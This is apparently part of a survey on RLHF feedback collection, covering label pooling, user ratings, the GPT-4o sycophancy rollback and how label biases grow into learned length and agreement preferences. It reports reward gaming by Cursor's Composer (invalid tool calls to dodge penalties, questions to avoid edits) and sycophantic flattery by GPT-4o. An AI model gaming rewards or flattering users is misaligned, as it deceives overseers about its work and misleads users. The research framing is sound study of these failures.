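Pooling labels across rounds has the best experimental support. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained small models through four rounds, with labels on 1,000 prompts per round. They fitted the reward model to the latest round only, to all the rounds together, or to a sample from all the rounds no larger than a single round. All three did much better than stopping after one round, and pooling everything did best. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

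By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had four times as many labels as the others, which probably explains most of its advantage. The sample, which mixed old and new labels without increasing the total, did only slightly better than the latest round alone. Old labels therefore seem useful mainly because there are a lot of them. They may also stop the policy from returning to old mistakes. If the developer deletes every label that penalized hot washes, for example, the new reward model is less likely to give hot washes a low score.

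A fixed model with 7 billion parameters supplied all the labels in this experiment, so an old label was as accurate as a new one. The open recipe from Dong and colleagues also pools the labels from every round, and it uses a model in place of raters because live human feedback was too expensive. Neither study can show whether pooling still works when people's standards change.

Meta's labels for its AI characters are better evidence on that point, since they came from people. The reward model lost little or no accuracy on the old batches when new ones were added, so the new labels evidently didn't contradict the old ones. Nie and colleagues attribute this to keeping the rating guidelines as consistent as they could. Pooling old and new labels may work less well if a company rewrites its guidelines partway through.

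### Giving recent labels more weight

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, developed a version of DPO for preferences that change over time. It multiplies each label's loss by

γ^(T - t - 1)

where T is the current time step, t is the step when the rater made the choice, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If each step is one round and γ is 0.9, a label from the latest round has a weight of 1, one from the round before has 0.9, and the weight halves about every six and a half rounds. When γ is close to 1, the method is almost the same as ordinary DPO.

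In the earlier example, new instructions favouring brevity cut raters' preference for the longer answer from 70% to 30%. After three old rounds and one new one, plain pooling gives the longer answer 60% of the labels, so the policy would keep writing long answers. With γ at 0.9, the longer answer's weighted share is still 58%. With γ at 0.5, it falls to 49%, so the shorter answer has the majority after a single new round. But the four rounds then have a combined weight of less than two full rounds, so the developer loses much of the benefit of collecting them.

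Son and colleagues tested the method on simulated changes in preference, switching suddenly or gradually between two reward models that scored responses differently. They also used the opinions of different groups of people. Their method clearly beat ordinary DPO when preferences changed and matched it when they didn't. This is encouraging, but switching reward models may be a much bigger change than a team of raters undergoes in a few months. Votes on Chatbot Arena, for instance, hardly changed in 2024.

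Weighting by date also treats two kinds of ageing alike. A label may be out of date because raters no longer agree with it, or because the policy no longer gives such answers. In the second case the judgement is still good, and the date is only a rough guide to how useful it is. The reweighting method of Ackermann and colleagues addresses this case more directly by basing the weight on how likely the current policy is to produce the labelled answers, but it doesn't account for changes in raters' preferences.

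Throwing away old labels makes the most sense when the developer knows they are wrong, for example after reversing an instruction. It can also work if each new batch is large. The fresh-answer method that Kim and colleagues analyse trains only on the latest batch in each round, but their result depends on that batch being large enough by itself.

### Speed and checking

Faster loops give fresher labels but leave less time to check them. The table shows this trade-off for the 20 raters when one is careless and the vendor takes five working days to notice.

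| Labels per update | Time to collect them | Comparisons per rater | Updates before the vendor notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6.4 minutes | About 3 | 375 |
| 2,500 | 4.2 hours | 125 | 9 |
| 25,600 | 43 hours | 1,280 | 0 |

Three comparisons are far too few to judge a rater by. After 125, a vendor might spot someone who always clicks on the left, but not someone who is only slightly worse than the other raters.

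How much a developer gains by moving up the table depends on how quickly labels age, and there is little evidence about that. At Meta, the reward model's accuracy on stored conversations had dropped to 57.2% by October 2024. It then scored 55.8% on November's batch and 57.5% on December's, so nearly all of the loss came with the first new batch. That batch seems to have differed from the old ones in ways that mattered more than the time that had passed. More recent labels did help somewhat, since a reward model trained on labels up to November predicted 61.9% of December's choices. These batches were about a month apart, so they can't show whether updating daily would be better than updating weekly. Some released products learn from their users' reactions within hours, but feedback from paid raters is rarely used that quickly.

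The harm from unchecked labels depends on what is wrong with them. If the careless rater clicks at random, an 80% preference becomes 78.5% in the pooled labels, which hardly matters. A habit that many raters share, such as favoring copied sentences in OpenAI's experiment, does more damage. A slower loop would give researchers time to read the summaries and notice the copying before the next round. The extra time wouldn't help if they looked only at how well raters agreed with one another.

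It also matters whether the developer can undo an update. In DeepMind's periodic method, the reward model and the policy both start again from scratch, so deleting the 1,200 bad labels before the next round removes their direct influence. Some of the later answers will still have come from a policy trained on those labels. Ziegler and colleagues also refitted the reward model from scratch, but they kept training the same policy. The experiments by Wolf and colleagues suggest that this approach is risky. Policies that restarted from the original model in each round were the most reliable, while those that continued from an overoptimised version often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. Restarting takes more computing, and the extra amount grows with every update.

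A developer can send answers to raters immediately and hold each label back until the checks are complete, but the labels will still be fresh only if the vendor finds bad raters quickly. In the example, the developer would have to hold every label for five days to be sure of catching the careless rater, and by then the labels would be no fresher than those in a weekly batch.

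## Feedback from the users of released products

A developer whose model is on the market can get judgements from its users faster than any vendor supplies them. Users rate answers, accept or reject suggestions and complain when something goes wrong, and the developer can record all of this as it happens. Feedback is explicit when the user means to give a judgement, such as a thumbs-down, and implicit when the developer interprets behaviour as a judgement, such as deleting a suggested line of code.

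### Thumbs, hearts and side-by-side choices

A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so it doesn't fit the Bradley-Terry formula, which compares two. A developer can train a classifier to predict the probability p that an answer gets a thumbs-up, and use p as a reward. The loss is -ln p for an answer that got a thumbs-up and -ln(1 - p) for one that didn't.

Users don't react to most answers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the heart reactions that users left on about 0.1% of messages in its Meta AI chatbot. The researchers built a training set of a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and counted the rest as negative, including answers that users liked but didn't react to.

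They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to the heart reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, from 1,000 to about 1,100 per million messages, and a larger weight raised it by 28%, to about 1,280. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person can send many.

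Despite these gains, helpfulness scores fell by 4% with the small weight and 16% with the larger one. The answers became more cheerful, and the share containing the word "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and 2.8%, respectively. Users tend to leave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so in the training data a message with "bye" was twice as likely as average to have a heart. The version with the larger weight sometimes produced repeated goodbyes when a user typed gibberish. Both versions also produced about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

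Nie and colleagues ran into similar problems with Meta's AI characters. Users often ignored a clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up to the final answer, so a classifier trained on these ratings preferred long answers over clarifying questions. The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down also varied between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests, so a classifier could predict ratings from the kind of conversation without learning which answers were better. Comparing two answers to the same prompt avoids that problem.

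Some chatbots ask users to choose between two answers, which produces an ordinary preference label. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists such choices among the measures OpenAI uses in trials with users. A choice doesn't show why the user made it, or whether they read both answers. Someone in a hurry may pick the shorter one, and users' standards can shift, as those of Chatbot Arena voters did.

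### Accepted and rejected code

Code editors that suggest the next few lines get a response to almost everything they show, because the programmer either accepts the suggestion or carries on without it. Suppose a developer gives the model 2 points for an accepted suggestion, takes away 1 for a rejected one, and gives 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer accepts with probability p, the expected reward is

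2p - (1 - p) = 3p - 1

This is positive only when p is above one third. Training on this reward teaches the model both what to suggest and when to suggest nothing. Raising the penalty to 4 points would move the threshold to two thirds.

A rejected code suggestion is hard to interpret. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) counts a suggestion as cancelled only if the programmer presses escape, clicks the mouse or moves the cursor. Someone who keeps typing may not have noticed the suggestion. Acceptance is ambiguous too, since a programmer may accept ten lines to keep two. Some tool developers therefore also measure how much of the accepted code remains later.

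The interface also affects these figures. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a test in which the company kept the model the same but stopped the editor from showing suggestions again after the programmer had ignored them. Dismissals per user fell by 22.4%. A developer who had changed the model at the same time could easily have attributed the drop to the new model. Microsoft used programmers' responses to test new versions of its model, while a language model graded the answers during reinforcement learning.

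### What users do next

A complaint contains more information than a thumbs-down. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or a no. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects. The method gives the model the objection and recalculates how likely each word of its original answer would have been. Training reinforces the words that became more likely and discourages those that became less likely, which here should be the unwanted explanation. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer, including the correct "yes".

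Learning from a user's objection works only if the objection is right and the model understands it. Results from real chat logs are mixed. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of users' follow-up messages helped on a test with short questions but not on one with longer, more complex questions.

Training on users' reactions can also fail when users are polite. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) trained small models every night on the day's apparently successful attempts, using simulated users, for up to a simulated year. In one shopping experiment, a second model judged from the users' reactions which attempts had succeeded. It counted polite ways of giving up as approval, and three of the five runs collapsed after the first night's training. A version that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict kept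 four of five runs close to the best achievable level for two weeks. Performance then declined, apparently because clear verdicts were scarce.

In a customer-service test, the simulated customers saw only the conversation, not whether the agent had completed the task. A model interpreted their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it chose for training, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it. Interpreting reactions more accurately can't solve this, because the customers didn't know the agent had failed. The collapses are weaker evidence about large products, since these models had fewer than 2 billion parameters and learned from only 30 tasks a day.

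### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI, the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent information.

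Offline tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't mention sycophancy. OpenAI decided that the users' positive response outweighed these doubts and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

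The user trial was poorly suited to catching flattery because it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. A model that had learned to earn more thumbs-up by flattering people would tend to do well on these measures. Ziegler and colleagues had the same difficulty in 2019, when raters from one vendor both supplied the training labels and judged the result.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

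In an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial separately but that together they may have contributed to the sycophancy. It believed the combination had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI said they had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

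OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier that week, said more bluntly that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It also said that OpenAI taught its models using signals such as thumbs ratings, so the April update may have increased the role of these ratings rather than introduced them. Both accounts support the view that user ratings contributed, but neither gives the weight of the new reward or compares the model with one trained without it, so they don't support an estimate of how much.

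Han and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that a reward based on users' reactions can change a model's personality, because their three versions of the model differed only in the weight of that reward. They measured cheerfulness and goodbyes, but didn't measure whether the model agreed with users who were wrong.

OpenAI promised to block releases over issues such as deception or personality, even when user trials looked good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before each release, rely more on hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It had already said it would weigh long-term satisfaction much more heavily when using feedback. This may be difficult. Han and colleagues warn that long-term outcomes, such as whether people keep using a chatbot, are much harder to predict from its answers than heart reactions are.

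### Cursor's live training

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has gone further than most in training on live use. It did this first with Tab, which suggests code, and later with Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues call the method "highly effective" for Tab but give figures only for Composer.

In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version of Composer and converts them into rewards. It then updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. Jackson and colleagues say that this speed keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy, and that the signal is so noisy that each update needs a large batch.

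In a live test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses were 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, and the post gives no starting rates or margins of error. The faster responses may also have pleased users, so better code may not explain the whole drop in complaints.

Cursor disclosed two ways in which Composer had gamed its reward. Composer sometimes has to call a tool, for example to read a file, and Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid calls. The model learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, which let it avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

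The second case involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it learned to ask a question instead of making a risky edit. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward, which would otherwise have sharply reduced how often Composer edited anything. Meta's heart reward, by contrast, made follow-up questions rarer.

Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to hide, because real users want their work done and won't accept a model that cheats. That is plausible for broken code, but Cursor's own monitoring caught the excessive questions. ChatGPT's users initially seemed to like the flattering model, so their reactions in the trial gave no warning.

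### Satisfied users stop answering

Cobot was an early program that learned from the people it talked to in LambdaMOO, an online text world. It started conversations, introduced people to each other and took part in word games. Users could reward or punish it, and it also treated a hug as a mild reward and a spank as a mild punishment. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues reported the results in *Cobot* in 2001.

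Over five months, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 people, or about one for every 20 actions. Most of them, 218 people, responded 20 times or fewer, while one responded 594 times, providing 19% of all the feedback. Isbell and colleagues had expected this. They had Cobot learn each person's preferences separately and combine those of whoever was in the room, which kept the most active users from dominating.

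Average reward fell over the five months, even though Cobot was learning what its most active users liked. For the most active one, it learned to start a word game called a roll call 99% of the time. Two of its nine possible actions were roll calls, so it would have started one 22% of the time by choosing at random. Isbell and colleagues suggest that reward fell because people got bored with actions they had once enjoyed, and because they stopped giving feedback once Cobot behaved as they wished. Their best evidence for the second reason is that two of the most dedicated users responded less and less often as Cobot adapted to them. That evidence comes from only two people, and boredom could have contributed there too.

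If satisfied users rate answers less often, ratings can get worse while a product improves. Suppose 90% of answers are good, and users give a thumbs-up to 2% of the good ones and a thumbs-down to 5% of the bad ones. About 78% of the ratings are positive. The developer then improves the model so that 95% of answers are good, but satisfied users now rate only 0.5% of them. The positive share falls to 66%, although there are half as many bad answers.

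### Users compared with paid raters

| | Users | Paid raters |
|---|---|---|
| Turnaround time | Hours, in Cursor's case | Often a week or more |
| Who answers | Whoever chooses to react | People the vendor selects |
| How often | From one message in a thousand to almost every code suggestion | Every item they receive |
| Incentive | Getting something done, or expressing a feeling | Getting paid and keeping the job |
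| Checking | Later behaviour, such as whether code stays in place | Gold questions, repeated items and second opinions |

Users know what they wanted from an answer, whereas raters often have to guess who the product is for. Users also bring real tasks and may have to live with the result, so a programmer whose code breaks finds out about a mistake that a rater might have missed. Jackson and colleagues say the hardest part of building a realistic training environment is simulating the person who directs the agent, and live use removes that problem.

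There is some evidence that users' reactions are informative. Han and colleagues used their heart classifier to score the answers of ten model versions that they hadn't trained directly to earn hearts. The scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried those versions. People who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to be using Meta AI in their second week, though they may have liked it more from the start.

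But the users who react aren't a random sample. Hearts were concentrated in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and training on them increased the frequency of hearts most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Someone who wants a tax rule explained may never leave a heart, so developers learn little from this reward about how to serve them. Pools of paid workers can be just as lopsided, as Anthropic's early one was, but a developer can see who is in them and reassign the work.

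Feedback from users is also harder to check, because a developer can't easily mix gold questions into someone's private conversation or ask a stranger to judge it again, and some users give misleading feedback on purpose. Finding a problem late does more harm when a model is updated often. OpenAI needed about two days of full release to recognise the problem with GPT-4o, and a product on Cursor's five-hour cycle could go through nine updates in that time.

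Users and paid raters can also play different roles. For Meta's AI characters, users provide many of the conversations and take part in the final tests, while paid raters' preferences supply the main reward. Nie and colleagues predict whether a user will give a thumbs-up or reply within ten minutes, but use these predictions only to help choose example answers for the model to imitate. They judged the signals too easy to game for direct use in reinforcement learning.

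## How labelling errors become learned values

A wrong label matters only if it changes the reward model's scores in a way that changes what the policy writes. If enough labels wrongly favour longer, more agreeable or more cautious answers, the policy can learn to write that way even on prompts that no rater saw. In that loose sense, it has learned a value. The number of errors matters less than whether they favour the same kind of answer.

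### Random mistakes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful raters choose the cold-water answer for the jumper with probability p, and that each label has a chance e of coming out the wrong way round because the rater misclicked or lost concentration. The share of labels that favour cold water is then

(1 - e)p + e(1 - p) = e + (1 - 2e)p

With p = 0.80 and e = 0.15, this is 0.71. The gap between the two scores falls from 1.39 to about 0.90, but cold water still scores higher, as it would for any flip rate below one half.

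A rater who clicks without reading picks the right answer half the time, so if 30% of the labels came from random clicking, 15% would be flipped. Even that much careless work mainly costs the developer money, because more labels are needed. For a close call with a flip rate of e, the developer needs about 1/(1 - 2e)² times as many labels to be equally sure which answer raters prefer. At a flip rate of 15%, that is roughly twice as many.

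Besides adding expense, random flips shrink clear preferences the most. At a 15% flip rate, a 95% preference falls to 81.5%, which halves the score gap from 2.94 to 1.48. A 60% preference falls to 57% and keeps about 70% of its gap. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies, because training also responds to the size of the gaps. A policy trained on flipped labels would therefore put relatively less weight on avoiding plainly bad answers. Raters probably make fewer mistakes on clear cases, though, which would reduce the effect.

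There is decent evidence that reward models cope with this kind of noise. Meta's reward models, for instance, did no better overall when they used only labels that three raters agreed on, though some of the disagreement was surely a matter of taste rather than error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite earlier work in which neural networks tolerated a lot of random label noise, but they warn that consistent errors are different.

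### A shortcut that many raters share

Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer wants concise answers. Careful raters choose the concise answer over a longer one 60% of the time. But 30% of the labels come from hurried raters who go by length and choose the concise answer only 20% of the time. The concise answer wins

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%

of the comparisons, so the reward model scores the longer answer higher. The arithmetic is the same as for a change in the rater pool. If the hurried raters had clicked at random instead, the concise answer would still have won 57%. With the length shortcut, it loses its majority once hurried raters supply more than a quarter of the labels.

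Buying more labels makes this worse. With 100 labels on such pairs, the concise answer still has about a three-in-ten chance of coming out ahead by luck, but with 10,000 the chance falls to about one in 30,000, so the developer is almost certain to get the wrong result.

The hurried raters don't have to influence one another for this to happen. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that raters who err in the same direction shift the average even if they err independently. If raters on the same team also tend to err together, the estimate becomes less precise. In their illustrative calculation, 1,000 raters in teams of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of the same team, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

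OpenAI's copied summaries may be a real case of raters sharing a shortcut. But this is hard to prove from labels alone, because raters can also be right to reward the feature they look for.

### How training enlarges a small gap

With the penalty β described earlier, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of one answer against another by exp(score gap/β). The table shows the result for the invented example, with β = 0.1 and a starting model that writes the concise answer half the time.

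| Raters | Concise answer wins | Score gap | Odds multiplied by | Policy writes the concise answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All careful | 60% | 0.41 | 58 | 98% of the time |
| 30% click at random | 57% | 0.28 | 17 | 94% |
| 30% go by length | 48% | -0.08 | 0.45 | 31% |

The length shortcut moved the labels by 12 percentage points and the policy by 67. Random clicking moved the policy by only four.

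The top row contains no labelling errors. Careful raters preferred the shorter answer 60% of the time, but after training the policy almost always writes it. When raters chose the longer answer, they perhaps had good reason. Some of what looks like a labelling error in a finished model may be a majority preference that training has exaggerated.

The formula describes an ideal policy trained to completion against a reward model that fits the labels perfectly. Real training can fall far short of that. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta tried to teach a small model sycophancy through its reward. They picked values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make an AI judge reward agreement, and wrote grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each one. After 1,000 training steps, models trained with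 the emphasised versions wrongly agreed with users only 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with the suppressed versions. This shows that a slanted reward can have a modest effect, though the experiment didn't test human labels because the judge was a language model.

### Longer answers

Length bias is the best-documented case of a slight bias in the labels becoming a large change in behaviour. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced it from the labels to the reward model to the final model, using 7-billion-parameter models. In one of the paper's datasets, WebGPT, which has 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to questions, the labels favoured longer answers only slightly. But the scores of a reward model trained on those labels had a correlation of 0.72 with length, and training against that reward model increased the average answer from 100 tokens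 to 230.

To find out how much of the improvement was due to length, the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training. Only 2% of the gain in reward remained. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on human labels. The judges' own preference for longer answers may explain part of this result but not all of it, because the policy trained with the formula wrote answers averaging just 118 tokens, and picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer text that the judges didn't prefer.

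Singhal and colleagues also balanced the labels so that longer answers had no advantage. The reward model's scores stopped correlating with length, but its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Either it had learned little from these labels besides length, or balancing removed too much useful data along with the bias. Tripling the penalty for moving away from the starting model kept answers to 120 tokens, as expected from the formula, but AI judges preferred the longer ones.

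The result varied between datasets. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, where users' upvotes served as labels, 53% of the gain in reward was unrelated to length. Answers to these questions were already close to the maximum length, so the policy had less room to lengthen them.

It is also debatable how much of this is error. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often value detail and some users explicitly ask for long answers. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) likewise calls it an oversimplification to attribute people's choices to length alone. A rater who picks the longer answer because it covers a second kind of stain has judged well. If the reward model then credits the length instead of the extra advice, the policy can mistakenly learn to pad its answers.

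Removing the reward for length can change a model's behaviour in other ways. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a penalty on every token. Its answers got shorter, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Neither side effect occurred without the penalty. The researchers conclude that training had started to reinforce another feature the reward model overrated. The shorter answers may also have left out caveats, which would explain some of the extra confidence but not the lost accuracy.

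### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy may be a more worrying learned value, since a model that agrees with false beliefs can do harm. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the raters' choices.

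Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer won. Truthfulness also helped, but no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. By the formula above, even a six-point advantage, which means winning 56% of otherwise equal comparisons, multiplies an answer's odds by 11 when β is 0.1.

During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to praise work that the user said they liked, and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when the researchers instead used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, some kinds of sycophancy became less common. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

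Sharma and colleagues also tested whether people can tell a correction from a persuasive falsehood. They showed crowdworkers pairs of answers to common misconceptions, in which one answer convincingly agreed with the user and the other explained why the user was wrong. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder. They couldn't look anything up, so some of their mistakes probably came from not knowing the facts rather than a wish to please.

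#### When training makes it worse

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived the conditions under which such labels make a policy more sycophantic. Their result depends on comparisons between an answer that agrees with a user's false belief and one that corrects it. If the Bradley-Terry model fits, the reward model favours agreement on average when the average log-odds of the agreeing answer being preferred are positive. A little training then makes agreement more common.

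An answer that agrees with a false belief can win most comparisons with corrections and still get a lower reward on average. Suppose an agreeing answer wins 60% of the time against nine out of ten corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is superb. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are -0.09, so the reward model favours correction. Heavier training can again change which kind of answer is favoured, because it depends more on the few answers with the highest scores. If the starting model almost never agrees with a particular false belief, training has little agreement to amplify.

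Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them all with public reward models. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Since the experiment started with finished reward models, it doesn't show whether raters' labels caused the models to favour agreeing answers on some questions.

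They also conjecture, without testing this, that sycophancy is worse when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, because that person may believe any misconception the prompt contains.

#### A weaker pattern in newer data

Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined labels in three datasets and found less reason for concern. They had a language model grade how much each answer validated what the user had said. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more validating one in 35.5% of pairs and the less validating one in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 percentage points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues collected in five countries. In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally validating.

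The preference was also often strongest where agreeing was appropriate. In Anthropic's data, the difference was 14.5 points for true factual claims and 3.4 points for invalid claims about morals or relationships. Chatbot Arena's voters were less discerning, with a difference of 23.4 points on those invalid claims, whereas Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less validating answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that this reflects people's tasks as well as the people themselves.

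These results weaken the claim that raters generally reward flattery, but they don't rule out a harmful effect. The more validating answer won about 59% of untied pairs in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena, close to the 60% preference that training could turn into near-uniformity in the invented example. The comparison is rough, because the more validating answers may have been better in other ways. Sharma and colleagues adjusted for such differences but didn't separate true claims from false ones, so neither study quite measures how much raters reward agreement for its own sake when the user is wrong.

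Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that sycophancy could arise without any mistaken labels. If most users in the data are right, raters who judge every answer correctly will mostly reward agreement. A reward model could then learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with users who are wrong.

### When the changed policy writes the next answers

In live collection, the policy that learned from one round's labels supplies the answers for the next. Suppose the hurried raters in the invented example keep judging answers by length. The effect on the policy depends on where each round of training starts. If the developer goes back to the original model every time, the policy writes the concise answer 31% of the time after every round, so the error persists but doesn't grow.

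If each round instead starts from the previous round's policy, and the penalty only limits movement away from that policy, the odds of a concise answer shrink by the same factor each round. The concise answer's share falls from 50% to 31%, 17%, 8% and then 4%. By then, only 7.5% of randomly drawn pairs contain one answer of each kind, compared with half at the start. So even if the hurried raters leave, the careful ones will seldom see the comparison that could correct the error.

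Some shortcuts also keep pushing the policy in the same direction as training continues. A rater who picks whichever answer is longer will choose 300 words over 200, then 400 over 300, whereas one who likes answers of about 200 words will stop rewarding length once the policy reaches 200. Llama 2's answers did get longer from batch to batch, though other changes over those weeks may explain it.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence for such a loop in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*. They used GPT-4o to infer which qualities, such as clarity, conciseness or vividness, lay behind the choices in a preference dataset, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model over four rounds of new prompts. With two standard methods, the mix of qualities the model favoured drifted further from the original each round. When the researchers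 assigned qualities to new prompts in the original proportions, the mix drifted less and the model did better on standard tests.

No people took part in those later rounds. One of the standard methods used a fixed reward model to pick the winners and the other used the policy's own scores, so nothing from outside could correct the policy when its preferences narrowed. Fresh human labels might have corrected it. Restoring the original mix is an improvement only if that mix was sound.

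Repeated rounds had more encouraging results in the simulation by Wolf and colleagues. After a single round, heavy training drove the policy's true score below zero. After four rounds, the score stayed positive under equally heavy training because the reward model had been trained on more of the answers the policy was now giving. A little overoptimisation remained whatever the researchers tried.

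Their stand-in rater, however, was right by definition. New rounds of feedback correct the reward model's wrong guesses about what raters would choose, but not distortions in the choices themselves. If every round contains the same distortion, the reward model gets better at predicting it.

### Inconsistent raters and real disagreement

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This suggests that unreliable raters may directly affect what a model would learn.

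Ghafouri and colleagues analyse two datasets, but this result comes only from *PluriHarms* (2026), for which Li, Mire and colleagues had 100 people score the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100. The prompts were requests that someone might send to a model, so the data contain no answers or preference labels. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train a reward model on the data, and they describe the effect of such filtering on reward models as an open question.

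To build their filter, they sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores, and used the result to split the raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. Then they repeatedly drew five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50.

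Drawing from the consistent half of raters instead of from everyone changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Drawing from the inconsistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The published figure may come from adding the two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%, though the paper doesn't explain it. The 11% is the better estimate of the effect of removing inconsistent raters.

Even that is hard to interpret as the removal of errors. Li, Mire and colleagues chose contentious prompts, aiming for 64% of them to fall near the middle of the harm scale, where a small shift can change the verdict. Each theme could include both mild and severe requests, so a careful rater who told them apart would look less consistent than one who scored nearly everything dangerous close to 100. The consistent half gave scores 13 points higher on average, so removing the other half left a stricter group,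 which would change some borderline verdicts even if nobody had made a mistake.

The paper's other dataset, PRISM, has clearer examples of unreliable scores. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, which is hard to explain by the person's values. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had scored an identical answer at least 15 points apart. They judged that in 25 there was no real preference to measure, as with the greeting. In another 14, the person seemed to have weighed competing considerations differently each time. The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent and classified them themselves, so the counts don't show how common either problem is.

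Li, Mire and colleagues instead interpret disagreement in the PluriHarms data as evidence of legitimate differences in what people consider harmful. For example, people who had experienced more abuse online tended to give higher scores. But the raters' measured traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits, while the content of the prompts explained 27%. So some of the disagreement reflects who the raters are, but much of it remains unexplained.

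A label is distorted if the rater would have chosen differently after reading both answers properly and understanding the instructions. If the rater would still make the same choice, the label reflects a disagreement. In the invented example, the 30% who favour longer answers might be hurrying, or they might be beginners who need the extra explanation. The labels and the trained policy would be the same either way. If those raters were hurrying, the policy has learned an error, but if they were beginners, it has learned what a narrow majority of this pool wanted, and removing them as unreliable would erase their view.

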